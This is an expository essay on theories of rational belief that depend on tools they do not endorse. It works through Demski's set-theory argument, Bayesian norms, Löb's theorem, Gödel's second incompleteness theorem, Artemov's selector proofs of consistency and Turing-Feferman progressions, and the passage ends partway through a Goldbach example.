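# Theories of rational belief that rely on tools they do not endorse

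## The problem, and how to list what a theory relies on

A theory of rationality is an account of how a reasoner ought to form and revise beliefs. Some theories count a belief as rational when it follows deductively from a set of axioms. Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree and gives rules for how the degrees should fit together and how they should change with new evidence. Applying any theory of rationality, or arguing for it, requires assumptions that the theory does not contain. The argument for a theory often uses principles that the theory, read strictly, does not endorse.

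A *tool* is any axiom, rule, concept or assumption that someone uses to apply or defend a theory. A theory *endorses* a tool if using the tool is correct by the theory's own standards. A *gap* is a tool that the theory's use or defence relies on but that the theory does not endorse. A gap need not be a mistake. Chemistry relies on arithmetic that chemists never justify, and this is acceptable because arithmetic is not part of chemistry's subject. Gaps are more awkward for a theory of rationality, because its subject is correct reasoning in general, which includes the reasoning used to defend the theory.

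### Demski's argument about set theory

Abram Demski (2021), in *Reflective Bayesianism*, makes the point with set theory, the theory of collections that mathematicians commonly use as a foundation for their subject. He draws on Kurt Gödel's result that an axiom system of this kind cannot prove itself free of contradiction unless it contains one, and on Alfred Tarski's result that it cannot discuss its own semantics, that is, the relation between its sentences and the things they are about. Yet the people who use set theory believe that it is free of contradiction, and Demski remarks that they would stop using it if they seriously doubted this. They also talk about what its sentences mean.

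None of this troubles a mathematician who holds only that the axioms are good ones. The trouble starts with a philosopher who holds that set theory is the ultimate foundation of rational thought. The argument against that philosopher runs as follows:

1. Set theory covers all correct thinking, so reasoning that goes beyond it is not correct.
2. A case for set theory includes reasoning about its consistency and about the meaning of its sentences.
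3. That reasoning goes beyond set theory.
4. By the philosopher's own standard, then, the case for set theory is incorrect thinking.

The argument depends mostly on the word "all" in the first premise. A philosopher can avoid the conclusion by claiming only that set theory captures a large and important part of correct thinking, but must then admit that some correct thinking lies outside it. One can also object to the second premise that it is possible to use a theory without ever arguing for it. Demski's remark about doubt partly answers this objection, because it implies that people who use the theory, as well as those who argue for it, believe it is consistent. The answer is incomplete because a student who has never thought about consistency does not doubt it, but does not obviously believe it either.

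The third premise is easy to overstate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out that Gödel's result concerns what one can derive inside a particular system, and that for many theories one can argue conclusively for consistency by other means. If anything, this makes the philosopher's position worse, because the reasoning that falls outside the theory may be good. Gödel drew a related conclusion in his Gibbs Lecture. As PlanetMath's *beyond formalism* reconstructs it, nobody can present a formal system as the whole of a mathematical theory and consistently claim to see, with mathematical rigour, that its axioms and rules are right.

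Demski concludes that the philosopher ends up in a strange position, using tools that are "irrational" by the standard they serve to defend. The argument leaves open whether this is a fault. It does not show that set theory is false, or even that the theory of rationality it is used to defend is a bad one.

### Formal theories and how people reason about them

A *formal theory* consists of a language with an exact grammar, a set of axioms in that language, and rules of inference. A mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A *proof* is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, which makes it useless. Two formal theories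 come up constantly in this field. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the whole numbers. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of Choice (ZFC) is the standard theory of sets, and it is more than strong enough to derive all ordinary mathematics.

Those definitions concern only strings of symbols. An *interpretation* gives the symbols meaning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) describes it, an interpretation fixes a domain of objects for the sentences to be about, assigns an object to each name, and assigns to each predicate the objects it is true of. A *model* of a theory is an interpretation in which all the theory's axioms are true. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with ordinary addition and multiplication, are a model of PA.

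A system of rules is *sound* if no proof leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and a theory is sound if everything it proves is true in the interpretation its users intend. Soundness is stronger than consistency. For example, a theory whose only axiom is that some number is larger than every other number is consistent, because the axiom is true of any nonempty finite set of numbers. But it is not sound as a theory of the whole numbers.

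When logicians prove something about a formal theory, they call the theory under study the *object theory* and the one in which they reason the *metatheory*. LibreTexts' *Object Language and Metalanguage* describes work in the metatheory as proving facts about logic, as opposed to using logic. A metatheory need not be stronger than its object theory, so reasoning about ZFC does not always go beyond ZFC. To study proofs as strings of symbols, logicians often work in Primitive Recursive Arithmetic, which is much weaker than PA and which they regard as unproblematic. Everything in Primitive Recursive Arithmetic is available inside ZFC, so a set theorist can prove a great deal about ZFC with tools that ZFC endorses. Only certain claims, including the claim that ZFC is consistent, require other tools.

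A metatheory also has its own rules, and these can clash with the object theory. One standard lemma of classical logic is that every consistent set of sentences is part of a consistent set that would become inconsistent if any other sentence were added. The proof builds the larger set in stages and assumes at each stage that the set so far is either consistent or not. This assumption uses the law of excluded middle, the principle that every claim is either true or not. Intuitionists, who do not accept that law in general, do not accept the lemma. An intuitionist who used the lemma to argue for intuitionistic logic would be relying on a result that intuitionistic logic does not supply.

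### Credence and conditionalisation

Bayesian epistemology replaces all-or-nothing belief with *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* identifies two core norms. Probabilism requires credences to obey the laws of probability: none is negative, the credences in a full set of exclusive possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in a claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. *Conditionalisation* governs change. On learning evidence E, the reasoner sets the new credence in any claim X to the old credence in X given E:

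new Cr(X) = Cr(X and E) / Cr(E), provided that Cr(E) is not 0.

Suppose a hypothesis H implies that an experiment will show E. A scientist gives credence 0.2 to H, 0.2 to H being false but E happening anyway, and 0.6 to neither H nor E. The experiment shows E. The scientist lowers the third credence to 0 and scales up the other two until they sum to 1, so credence in H rises from 0.2 to 0.5, as does credence in E without H. The characteristic feature of this rule is that it preserves the ratio between the credences in the remaining possibilities.

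A reasoner's *prior* is the set of credences she has before seeing any evidence. The two norms leave it largely open. After a scientist has seen a hundred ravens, all black, her prior determines whether she should become more confident that the next one will be black. Some priors that satisfy both norms make her less confident.

### Simple and reflective belief

Demski is interested more broadly in the difference between simple and reflective belief in a theory. *Simple belief* means accepting the theory's explicit claims, and *reflective belief* means accepting the further claims that would justify them. A set theorist who works from the axioms has simple belief in set theory, and moves to reflective belief by also accepting that the axioms are consistent and true of something.

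Demski takes a joke by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about three schools of ethics to show that people who reason faithfully from a theory can end up recommending a rival. Consequentialists judge actions by their effects, deontologists by whether they comply with moral rules, and virtue ethicists by what a person of good character would do. In the joke, the rules prescribe consequentialism, good people are deontologists, and virtue ethics is what works. If all of this were true, a consequentialist, who judges moral outlooks by their effects too, ought to recommend virtue ethics because it has the best effects. A virtue ethicist would recommend deontology because good people are deontologists, and a deontologist would recommend consequentialism because the rules prescribe it.

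So a person can hold a view without endorsing it, or the reverse. Demski calls a reasoner *reflectively consistent* when the method it uses is also the one it endorses. The joke describes a more drastic failure than the set-theory case, because the consequentialist's own standard favours something else, whereas set theory does not settle whether it is consistent. A check that recorded only "endorsed" or "not endorsed" would miss this difference.

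Demski applies the distinction to Bayesians. His simple Bayesian reasons by the laws of probability and updates by conditionalisation. His reflective Bayesian also believes, on any of several grounds, that this is the right way to reason. He notes that the reflective Bayesian is an idealisation, because no human can reason in a perfectly Bayesian way. An actual Bayesian philosopher therefore reasons at least partly by a method other than the one they endorse.

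Demski gives no formal definition of reflective belief. He thinks that several are possible and says he means any of them. In the discussion below the post, he distinguishes some candidates. Reflective belief might require that an argument for the further view exists, that the reasoner recognises the argument, or that the reasoner would recognise it on hearing it. The choice matters for the joke, because a consequentialist who has never looked into the effects of virtue ethics has reflective belief in it on the first reading but not on the second.

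Deciding what counts as someone's position is also difficult. Demski lists three candidates: what the author explicitly asserts, the outlook from which a person would make those assertions, and the outlook the assertions would recommend. Checking a theory honestly requires keeping these apart, which is easiest if they are written down separately.

### The list

The inventory has three parts: what the theory states, what using it presupposes, and what its defence uses.

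For the first part, the checker copies out the axioms, rules and norms in their most exact version, because a single word can change what they forbid. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formal statement, credences ought to change "by and only by" conditionalisation on new evidence. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity implies a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in general relativity, though he had made no new observation. On the usual reading of the norm, the word "only" forbids this change. Without that word, a checker would record the change as one that the theory of rational belief does not address.

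The second part is harder, since presuppositions of use are seldom stated. Demski's remark about doubt suggests a way to find them, which is to ask whether a user who came seriously to doubt a given assumption could sensibly go on using the theory. By this test, consistency is clearly a presupposition, and so are assumptions that every reasoner needs, such as a working memory. A checker can usually leave out those general assumptions, but not when the theory claims to cover all correct thinking, because that claim also covers trust in memory. Presuppositions can also be found in the set-up that comes before the norms. The formal statement of Bayesianism begins with a set of possibilities that are "mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive", but neither norm covers how to draw up such a set or how to know that nothing is missing from it.

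The third part depends on which defence the checker has in mind. The best-known defence of probabilism is the Dutch book argument. Consider a person with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, which sum to more than 1. If credences fix the prices at which bets are acceptable, this person will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the person spends $105 to receive $100 and loses $5 whether or not the claim is true. The conclusion is that the credences were defective. The argument relies on a principle that connects credences with betting prices, a mathematical proof that credences which break the laws of probability expose a person to a sure loss, and the judgement that nobody should be open to such a loss. The first and third are claims about action, and neither is part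 of the two norms.

Other defences rely on other tools. One treats credences as estimates of truth and counts a set of credences as defective if some alternative would be more accurate however the world turned out. This argument doesn't need bets, but it does need a measure of accuracy and a rule of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* identifies the rule as an epistemic version of dominance, a principle from decision theory. A third defence appeals to how well the norms account for practices that already seem reasonable, weighed against how simple the norms are. It relies on intuitions about reasonable practice and on a preference for simplicity. A claim that Bayesianism has a gap here is therefore incomplete unless it names the defence.

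Working from original arguments rather than summaries also helps, because summaries can leave out assumptions. Demski describes how this happens. An author states a result together with the technical assumptions that make it true. A careful populariser says only that the result holds "under some technical assumptions", and readers remember the result. Demski suspects that even the original authors may forget the assumptions when they are not thinking hard about them.

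### Four classes

Each tool on the list goes into one of four classes. The checker looks first at the theory's language and then at its verdict.

- *Not expressible*: the theory's language has no means of stating the tool.
- *Endorsed*: the language can state it, and the theory's standards count its use as correct.
- *Rejected*: the language can state it, and the theory's standards count its use as incorrect.
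- *Not mentioned*: the language can state it, and the theory's standards settle the matter neither way.

The last class is broader than its name suggests, because it includes sentences that a formal theory can express but neither proves nor refutes. If someone adds a claim of completeness, that whatever the theory does not license is incorrect, every tool in the class becomes a rejected one, which empties the class. Demski's philosopher adds this claim. *Logical Akrasia* (Andersen 2024) draws a corresponding distinction between principles that a person's logic does not endorse and principles that it rejects, and notes that the distinction can disappear in the same way.

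The table applies the list to ZFC (without the philosopher's additional claim) and to the two Bayesian norms. The classes are the ones a first reading suggests.

| Case | Part of the list | Tool | Class | Needs a test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set theorist | Stated | The axioms of ZFC and the rules of logic | Endorsed | No |
| Set theorist | Presupposed in use | ZFC is consistent | Not mentioned | Yes |
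| Set theorist | Presupposed in use | Everything ZFC proves is true | Not expressible | Yes |
| Set theorist | Used in defence | An account of what the sentences of ZFC mean | Not expressible | Yes |
| Set theorist | Used in defence | All correct thinking is thinking within ZFC | Not expressible | No |
| Bayesian | Stated | Probabilism and conditionalisation | Endorsed | Yes |
| Bayesian | Presupposed in use | The truth is among the hypotheses considered | Not mentioned | Yes |
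| Bayesian | Presupposed in use | A prior that favours induction | Not mentioned | No |
| Bayesian | Presupposed in use | Revising credences after a calculation | Rejected | Yes |
| Bayesian | Used in defence | Deductive logic | Endorsed | No |
| Bayesian | Used in defence | The link between credences and bets, and the rule against sure losses | Not mentioned | No |

Demski mentions consistency and semantics together, but they belong to different classes. Proofs are finite sequences of symbols, which mathematicians can code as numbers, so "ZFC proves no contradiction" becomes a statement of arithmetic. ZFC can express this statement but lacks a proof of it, whereas it seems unable even to express its own semantics. A set theorist might supply the missing proof by adding an axiom, but expressing the semantics calls for a richer language. Both entries rest on theorems with exact conditions,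 so the checker must confirm that ZFC meets them before relying on either entry. The entry about truth needs particular care, because a theory without a general notion of truth may still be able to make the claim one sentence at a time.

No theorem is needed to show that ZFC cannot express the claim about all correct thinking. The language of ZFC has only a symbol for membership and the vocabulary of logic, so it has no terms for thinking or correctness. The philosopher's defence therefore counts as incorrect only because of this claim, which the philosopher added to the axioms.

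For Bayesian theories, reading the norms is enough to classify the entries on bets and priors, though the classification of priors depends on the kind of Bayesian. Subjective Bayesians permit every prior that satisfies the coherence norms, so they permit a prior that favours induction but do not prefer it to its rivals. Objective Bayesians add a norm that spreads credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is reason to do otherwise, so a checker would have to classify the prior again against the longer list of norms. Probabilism endorses the results of deductive logic, since it requires credence 1 in every logical truth, but the question of how a reasoner finds out which claims are logical truths belongs with the entry on calculation. That entry may also change class, because some Bayesians revise the norm in response to cases like Einstein's.

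The table's entry for the two norms needs a test, even though it looks the most secure. The norms prescribe conditionalisation, and in that sense the theory endorses its own rule. But a reasoner who obeys them also has credences about which ways of updating lead to good results, and Demski argues that those credences can favour a different rule. His argument depends partly on the entry about hypotheses. Conditionalisation usually finds the truth and leads to good decisions if the truth is among the hypotheses the reasoner considers. Otherwise there is no such guarantee, and neither norm gives the reasoner any way to tell whether the truth is among them.

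## Can the theory prove its own consistency?

For a formal theory, one item on the list has an exact test. Anyone who uses ZFC presupposes that it is consistent, and a theorem Gödel published in 1931 settles whether ZFC can prove this. The theorem holds only under certain conditions, and people often draw conclusions from it that do not follow, so anyone applying the test needs to know how the proof works.

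Once formulas and proofs are coded as numbers, a mechanical procedure can check whether a given number codes a proof of a given formula in a formal theory T, and this procedure can be described in arithmetic. *Prov(A)* is the arithmetical sentence stating that some number codes a T-proof of A. *Con(T)* states that no number codes a T-proof of 0 = 1. Any other contradiction would work in place of 0 = 1.

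### The derivability conditions

The proof uses three facts about Prov, which logicians call the derivability conditions. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives them in this form, where the arrow means "if ... then":

1. If T proves A, then T proves Prov(A).
2. T proves: Prov(A → B) → (Prov(A) → Prov(B)).
3. T proves: Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)).

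The first condition holds because a proof is a finite object, and T can do the finite calculation that checks it. The second holds because anyone who has a proof of A → B and a proof of A can join them and add one line to get a proof of B. The third resembles the first, but the first can be observed from outside T, whereas the third requires T itself to prove a general claim about checking proofs, which takes some mathematical induction. PA has more than enough, and so does a much weaker theory called IΣ₁, which allows induction only for simple formulas. In Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction axioms, the third condition may fail.

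### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a result from which Gödel's follows in one line:

If T proves Prov(A) → A, then T proves A.

The proof needs a sentence that refers to itself. A standard construction, the diagonal lemma, supplies one: for any property of code numbers that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that its own code number has the property. Applied here, it yields a sentence L such that T proves

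L ↔ (Prov(L) → A).

The argument then runs as follows.

1. T proves L → (Prov(L) → A). This is half of the equivalence.
2. T proves Prov(L → (Prov(L) → A)), by condition 1.
3. T proves Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → A), by condition 2.
4. T proves Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(A)), by condition 2 again.
5. T proves Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)), by condition 3.
6. T proves Prov(L) → Prov(A), from steps 4 and 5.
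7. Now suppose that T proves Prov(A) → A. With step 6, T proves Prov(L) → A.
8. T proves L, from step 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. T proves Prov(L), by condition 1.
10. T proves A, from steps 7 and 9.

The *soundness schema* for T consists of all sentences of the form Prov(A) → A. People who use T to find out what is true rely on every one of these sentences, but by Löb's theorem, T proves Prov(A) → A only if it already proves A, in which case the conditional follows trivially. For example, T can prove "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true" only if T can prove Goldbach's conjecture. The same theorem causes difficulties for agents that want to trust their own future reasoning.

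### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Let A be 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the sentence Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to the negation of Prov(0 = 1), which is Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1. Hence, if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T).

Con(T) is a weak instance of the soundness schema, since it only rules out proofs of a contradiction. As *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) states, consistent theories of this kind do not prove even the weakest instances of the schema.

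### The example of set theory

A theory can often prove the consistency of a weaker one. For example, ZFC proves Con(PA) because it proves that the set of whole numbers exists. ZFC can define what it means for a sentence of arithmetic to be true of that set. It can then prove that the axioms of PA are true of the set, that the rules of logic preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is false, so PA does not prove 0 = 1.

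Repeating the argument for ZFC requires a set that is a model of ZFC. The collection of all sets is not itself a set, so it cannot be that model, and if ZFC is consistent, it does not prove that any set is a model of ZFC. Set theorists can add an axiom which implies that such a set exists. An *inaccessible cardinal* is an uncountable size so large that one cannot reach it from below, either by forming the set of all subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. If κ is inaccessible, the sets that can be built in fewer than κ stages form a set in which all the axioms of ZFC are true. So ZFC with the axiom "there is an inaccessible cardinal" proves Con(ZFC). If this stronger theory is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. A theory with two inaccessible cardinals proves the consistency of the theory with one but, if consistent, does not prove its own.

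Chow (2019), in *Forward*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, points out that for any finite set of axioms of ZF (ZFC without the axiom of Choice), ZF proves that those axioms have a model. A derivation of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so a single proof covering every finite set would establish ZF's consistency. But ZF proves each of these results separately, and no single proof in ZF covers them all.

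### Consistent theories that prove falsehoods

If a consistent theory T meets the conditions, then adding the false axiom "T is inconsistent", the negation of Con(T), produces another consistent theory. Otherwise, T could prove Con(T) by assuming its negation and deriving a contradiction, but T cannot prove Con(T).

The new theory implies that some number codes a T-proof of 0 = 1, although no such number exists. Yet it also proves that 0 does not code such a proof, that 1 does not, and so on for every number anyone could write down. Grobner shows that these results are compatible because the theory has models in which the ordinary numbers are followed by extra "non-standard" elements, one of which satisfies the formula for coding a proof of 0 = 1.

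Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it does guarantee that some of what T proves is true. If T is consistent and proves that every number has some property that a calculation can check, then every number does have it. If a number lacked the property, T could prove this by calculation and would contradict itself. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, uses the exact version of this fact, in which Con(T) is equivalent to the soundness of T for sentences of that form. Consistency does not guarantee the truth of a proved claim that a number with such a property exists, and the false axiom above is a claim of this kind. A set theorist who had established Con(ZFC) would still have to show that everything ZFC proves is true.

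The example also affects how a checker classifies consistency. Let U be PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". Every proof in PA is also a proof in U, so U proves that U is inconsistent. U can express its own consistency and refutes it, so Con(U) is classed as *rejected*. The first reading of ZFC put Con(ZFC) under *not mentioned*, which means that ZFC neither proves nor refutes it. Gödel's theorem shows that ZFC does not prove Con(ZFC) if ZFC is consistent. Showing that ZFC does not refute Con(ZFC) requires the stronger assumption that ZFC proves no false existence claims about numbers.

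### What does not follow

The theorem gives no reason to doubt that T is consistent. It applies to theories whose theorems are all true and to PA, whose consistency few mathematicians question, as well as to speculative extensions of set theory. T lacks a proof of its own consistency because of the way its proofs can be described within T, whether or not its axioms are dubious.

Even if T proved Con(T), the proof would not reassure someone who seriously doubted T, because an inconsistent theory would prove its own consistency too. If T meets the derivability conditions, such a proof would in fact show that T is inconsistent, since by Löb's theorem T would then also prove 0 = 1.

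The theorem shows that the set theorist's theory T, if consistent, cannot prove Con(T). It leaves open how much this matters, whether accepting T commits someone to Con(T), and whether someone can be entitled to believe Con(T) without a proof.

### When the test applies

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to a theory T under four conditions. A mechanical procedure must be able to recognise T's axioms. T must contain enough arithmetic to satisfy the derivability conditions, or interpret that arithmetic in its own language, as ZFC does. T must be consistent, and Con(T) must use a provability formula that satisfies the derivability conditions.

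Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to whatever formal mathematics a Bayesian uses to calculate with probabilism and conditionalisation. It does not apply directly to probabilism and conditionalisation themselves, because they are norms for credences and contain no axioms of arithmetic.

Dan Willard gave up some arithmetic to construct theories that prove their own consistency. Unlike PA, these theories do not prove that any two numbers have a product, although they can state that a particular number is the product of two others. The usual argument that a theory cannot prove its own consistency needs very large code numbers, and it breaks down here because these theories cannot show that such numbers exist. The proof of consistency is less impressive than it sounds, because each theory has an axiom stating that the theory, including that axiom, is consistent. Willard's achievement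 is to show, from outside the theory, that adding this axiom does not produce a contradiction.

Small changes to a system can make Gödel's theorem apply again. Willard (2016), in *On How the Introducing of a New θ Function Symbol*, cites one of his results about a system that assumes every two numbers have a sum and can partly verify its own consistency, and another that extends Gödel's theorem to systems that assume sums but not products. Whether the theorem applies depends largely on which proofs the consistency claim covers, since a theory may be able to rule out contradictory proofs in a restricted format but not all ordinary ones. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, calls his systems boundary cases and accepts that Gödel's theorem sharply limits their strength. They would not help a philosopher who claims that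 a theory covers all correct thinking. The theory could then verify its own consistency, but ordinary multiplication would be a tool that it does not endorse.

The fourth requirement is the easiest to miss. In 1960 Solomon Feferman showed that whether PA proves its own consistency depends on how one describes PA's axioms. Suppose a sentence counts as an axiom exactly when it is both an axiom of PA and consistent together with all the PA axioms that precede it in order of code number. Since PA is consistent, this description picks out exactly the axioms of PA. But PA can prove that the theory described this way is consistent, because any derivation uses finitely many axioms, and the last of these in the ordering counts as an axiom only if all the axioms up to and including it are consistent together. The derivation therefore cannot end in a contradiction. This definition of provability satisfies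 the first two derivability conditions but fails the third.

J. Barkley Rosser's alternative definition of provability has a similar effect. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, explains that a Rosser proof of a sentence is an ordinary proof of it, provided that no proof of its negation has a smaller code number. Even Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory, can prove that any consistent theory containing it has no Rosser proof of 0 = 1. It can also prove this for many inconsistent theories, because such a theory only needs a proof of 0 ≠ 1 with a smaller code number than any of its proofs of 0 = 1. Anyone checking a theory that proves its own "consistency" should therefore look at how the consistency sentence defines a proof.

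The table shows where the consistency of each theory belongs in the four classes, if Con(T) has its standard form.

| Theory T | What T proves about Con(T) | Class of Con(T) |
|---|---|---|
| PA, if sound | Neither Con(T) nor its negation | Not mentioned |
| ZFC, if sound | Neither Con(T) nor its negation | Not mentioned |
| ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal, if sound | Neither Con(T) nor its negation | Not mentioned |
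| PA with "PA is inconsistent", if PA is consistent | The negation of Con(T) | Rejected |
| Willard's systems | Con(T), in the restricted form the axiom gives it | Endorsed |
| Any inconsistent theory with enough language to state Con(T) | Both | Endorsed and rejected |

### Consistency as a series of claims

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that PA can prove its own consistency after all, because Con(PA) is not the right way to express it. Artemov does not dispute Gödel's mathematics. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, starts from David Hilbert, who in the 1920s hoped to prove the consistency of mathematics by elementary means. On Artemov's reading, Hilbert treated consistency as a series of claims about particular derivations:

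C(0), C(1), C(2), ...

where C(n) states that n does not code a derivation of a contradiction in PA. Con(PA) replaces the series by one sentence, "for all x, C(x)". In PA the single sentence is stronger. PA proves every member of the series, so adding all of them as axioms adds nothing, whereas adding Con(PA) gives a stronger theory. The reason is again the non-standard models, in which C(n) holds for each ordinary number and fails for some extra element.

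What would it be to prove an infinite series in PA? Proving each member separately is too weak, Artemov argues, because PA may have no way of showing that all the proofs exist. He proposes a *selector proof*, which has two parts. One is a procedure s that takes any number n and computes a proof in PA of C(n). The other is a single proof in PA that the procedure always succeeds:

PA proves: for all x, s(x) codes a proof in PA of C(x).

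Artemov's procedure finds a limit on the logical complexity of the formulas in a derivation D. PA has no definition of truth for all arithmetical sentences, but it has a separate definition for each level of complexity. The procedure picks one that covers D and builds a proof that every line of D is true by that definition, by showing that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth. Since 0 = 1 is not true by that definition, it does not occur in D. The definition can vary with the derivation, so the procedure never needs one that covers every derivation.

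Mathematicians do reason like this. PA's induction principle is an infinite series of axioms, one for each formula, and textbooks derive variants of it by explaining how to construct a proof for any given formula. Artemov also discusses an example that Moshe Vardi put to him. The theory PA^ω is built by starting with PA, adding Con(PA), then adding the consistency of the result, and so on through all the finite stages. Given a derivation in PA^ω, one can find a finite stage that contains all the axioms it uses. The consistency of that stage is an axiom of PA^ω, so the derivation does not end in a contradiction. Each step of this argument can be carried out in PA^ω, but PA^ω does not prove Con(PA^ω).

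In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) uses such cases to describe more exactly what Gödel's theorem rules out. He calls a proof about all numbers *compact* if the proofs of its instances all use axioms from one finite set of PA's axioms. Gödel's theorem rules out compact proofs of consistency. Artemov's proof is not compact, because more complex derivations require more of PA's induction axioms.

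Other logicians have objected to the argument. Chow doubts that it offers any new philosophical insight, because results such as ZF's proofs about its own finite parts have long been known. Heck (2019), in *Forward*, asks what it could be to understand Con(PA) other than in its standard interpretation. In that interpretation "for all x" covers only 0, 1, 2 and so on, so Con(PA) states exactly that no derivation ends in a contradiction. This seems to be the right account of what the sentence means. Although the extra elements in some models show that PA cannot prove the sentence, they do not show that people who assert it are talking about those elements. If they did, every general statement about numbers would have the same problem.

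Heck also argues that the series is too easy to prove. The weak theory IΣ₁ can prove that, for each n, a theory T proves "n does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1", even where T is PA with 0 = 1 as an additional axiom. This is because an inconsistent T proves everything, while a consistent T can confirm by calculation that n does not code such a proof. Artemov replied that he had already considered and rejected the notion Heck attacked. Heck answered that the proof in Artemov's paper is an informal version of the same thing.

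In later work, Grobner turns the argument from cases into a selector proof that works for any theory with mechanically recognisable axioms and a modest amount of arithmetic. If n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, its procedure writes out the calculation that shows this. If n does code one, the procedure extends that proof by deriving "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" from 0 = 1. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, agrees that a procedure of this kind meets the formal definition but denies that it gives a genuine proof of consistency. He also requires an ordinary mathematical argument that would fail if the theory were inconsistent, and he uses the formal version only to check that this argument uses no outside assumptions. He answers the complaint that this depends on an informal judgement by arguing that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem does too, since someone has to judge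 that Con(PA) expresses consistency and that Rosser's sentence does not.

That reply is fair, but a result in Gadsby shows how much it depends on the informal judgement. A theory T has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". If W is T itself, this is trivial because it has the form "if P, then P", so the existence of a selector proof provides no information about whether T is consistent. Gadsby does not take sides on Artemov's interpretation, and finds selector proofs useful for comparing different theories. The same result limits what they can show, since PA, if consistent, has no selector proof that PA with Con(PA) added is consistent.

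Everything then rests on the informal argument, which assumes that the axioms of PA are true. Artemov accepts that the value of such a proof depends on how far one already trusts the theory. A checker can record the two readings as separate tools. PA endorses the series but not the general claim. Users of a theory normally rely on the general claim, because they are confident in advance that no derivation, written down or not, will end in a contradiction. To get from "for each n, T proves C(n)" to "for each n, C(n)", they have to assume that what T proves about these matters is true, and T does not supply that general assumption either.

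### Moving to a stronger theory

Someone who accepts that T cannot prove Con(T) may add Con(T) as an axiom. The new theory, T + Con(T), proves that T is consistent. Adding the whole soundness schema for T goes further, since Con(T) is only one of its instances. In both cases the new theory, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

Knowing that a theory T is consistent is not enough to conclude that T + Con(T) is consistent. One also needs to know that T does not prove its own inconsistency. For example, the theory U, which is PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent", is consistent if PA is. But U proves that U is inconsistent, so adding Con(U) produces a contradiction. If T is sound, then T + Con(T) is also sound, and one can add the new theory's consistency statement in turn.

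Repeating this step for all the finite stages leads to a theory like Vardi's PA^ω, which also fails to prove its own consistency, so one can add its consistency too. Mathematicians use *ordinals* to number the stages of a process that continues past all the finite ones. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers, and is followed by ω + 1, and so on. In 1939 Alan Turing studied sequences of theories numbered in this way. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) describes the construction in modern terms. Stage 0 is the original theory. Each successor stage adds the soundness schema for the stage before it. A stage such as ω, which has no immediate predecessor, combines all the earlier stages.

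A reasoner can use a theory in the sequence only if a mechanical procedure can recognise its axioms. At infinite stages, this requires a program that describes the ordering of the stages, called a *presentation* of the ordinal. One ordinal has many presentations, and the theorems available at a given stage depend on which one the reasoner uses.

Turing proved that if every number passes some check that a calculation can carry out, then some presentation of ω + 1 yields a theory that proves that every number passes. He conjectured that every true sentence of arithmetic is likewise provable at some stage under some presentation. In 1962 Feferman showed that this is false for Turing's version of the sequence but true for a slightly stronger one, which adds the *uniform* soundness schema. For each formula A(x), this schema contains the sentence "for every number n, if T proves A(n), then A(n)".

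The stages need not be very far along. Logicians rank arithmetical sentences by how many times they alternate between "for all" and "there is". Pakhomov and colleagues prove that a presentation of ω^n + 1 is enough to prove any true sentence that begins with "for all" and has 2n + 1 alternating blocks of quantifiers. They also show that this bound cannot be lowered in general, because some true sentences with 2n blocks cannot be proved at stages up to ω^n under any presentation that PA can verify to be a linear ordering.

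By Feferman's theorem, a reasoner who begins with PA and keeps endorsing the soundness of whatever they already accept could, on some path, prove every arithmetical truth. This seems to close the gap completely, but the reasoner has to choose the path, and that is difficult. A simplified version of Turing's method, applied to Goldbach's conjecture (the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), shows why.

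1. Describe a theory V as follows. List the axioms of PA and add the consistency of each finite stage in turn, as for PA^ω. While doing so, check the even numbers one by one.
2. If a counterexample to the conjecture ever turns up, add the sentence Con(V) to the list. The diagonal lemma allows the description to refer to V in this way.
3. PA can prove that if the conjecture is false, then V contains Con(V) as an axiom. PA can also prove Gödel's theorem for V, so it proves that if the conjecture is false, V is inconsistent.
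4. Now take the next step and add Con(V) to V. The result proves Goldbach's conjecture.

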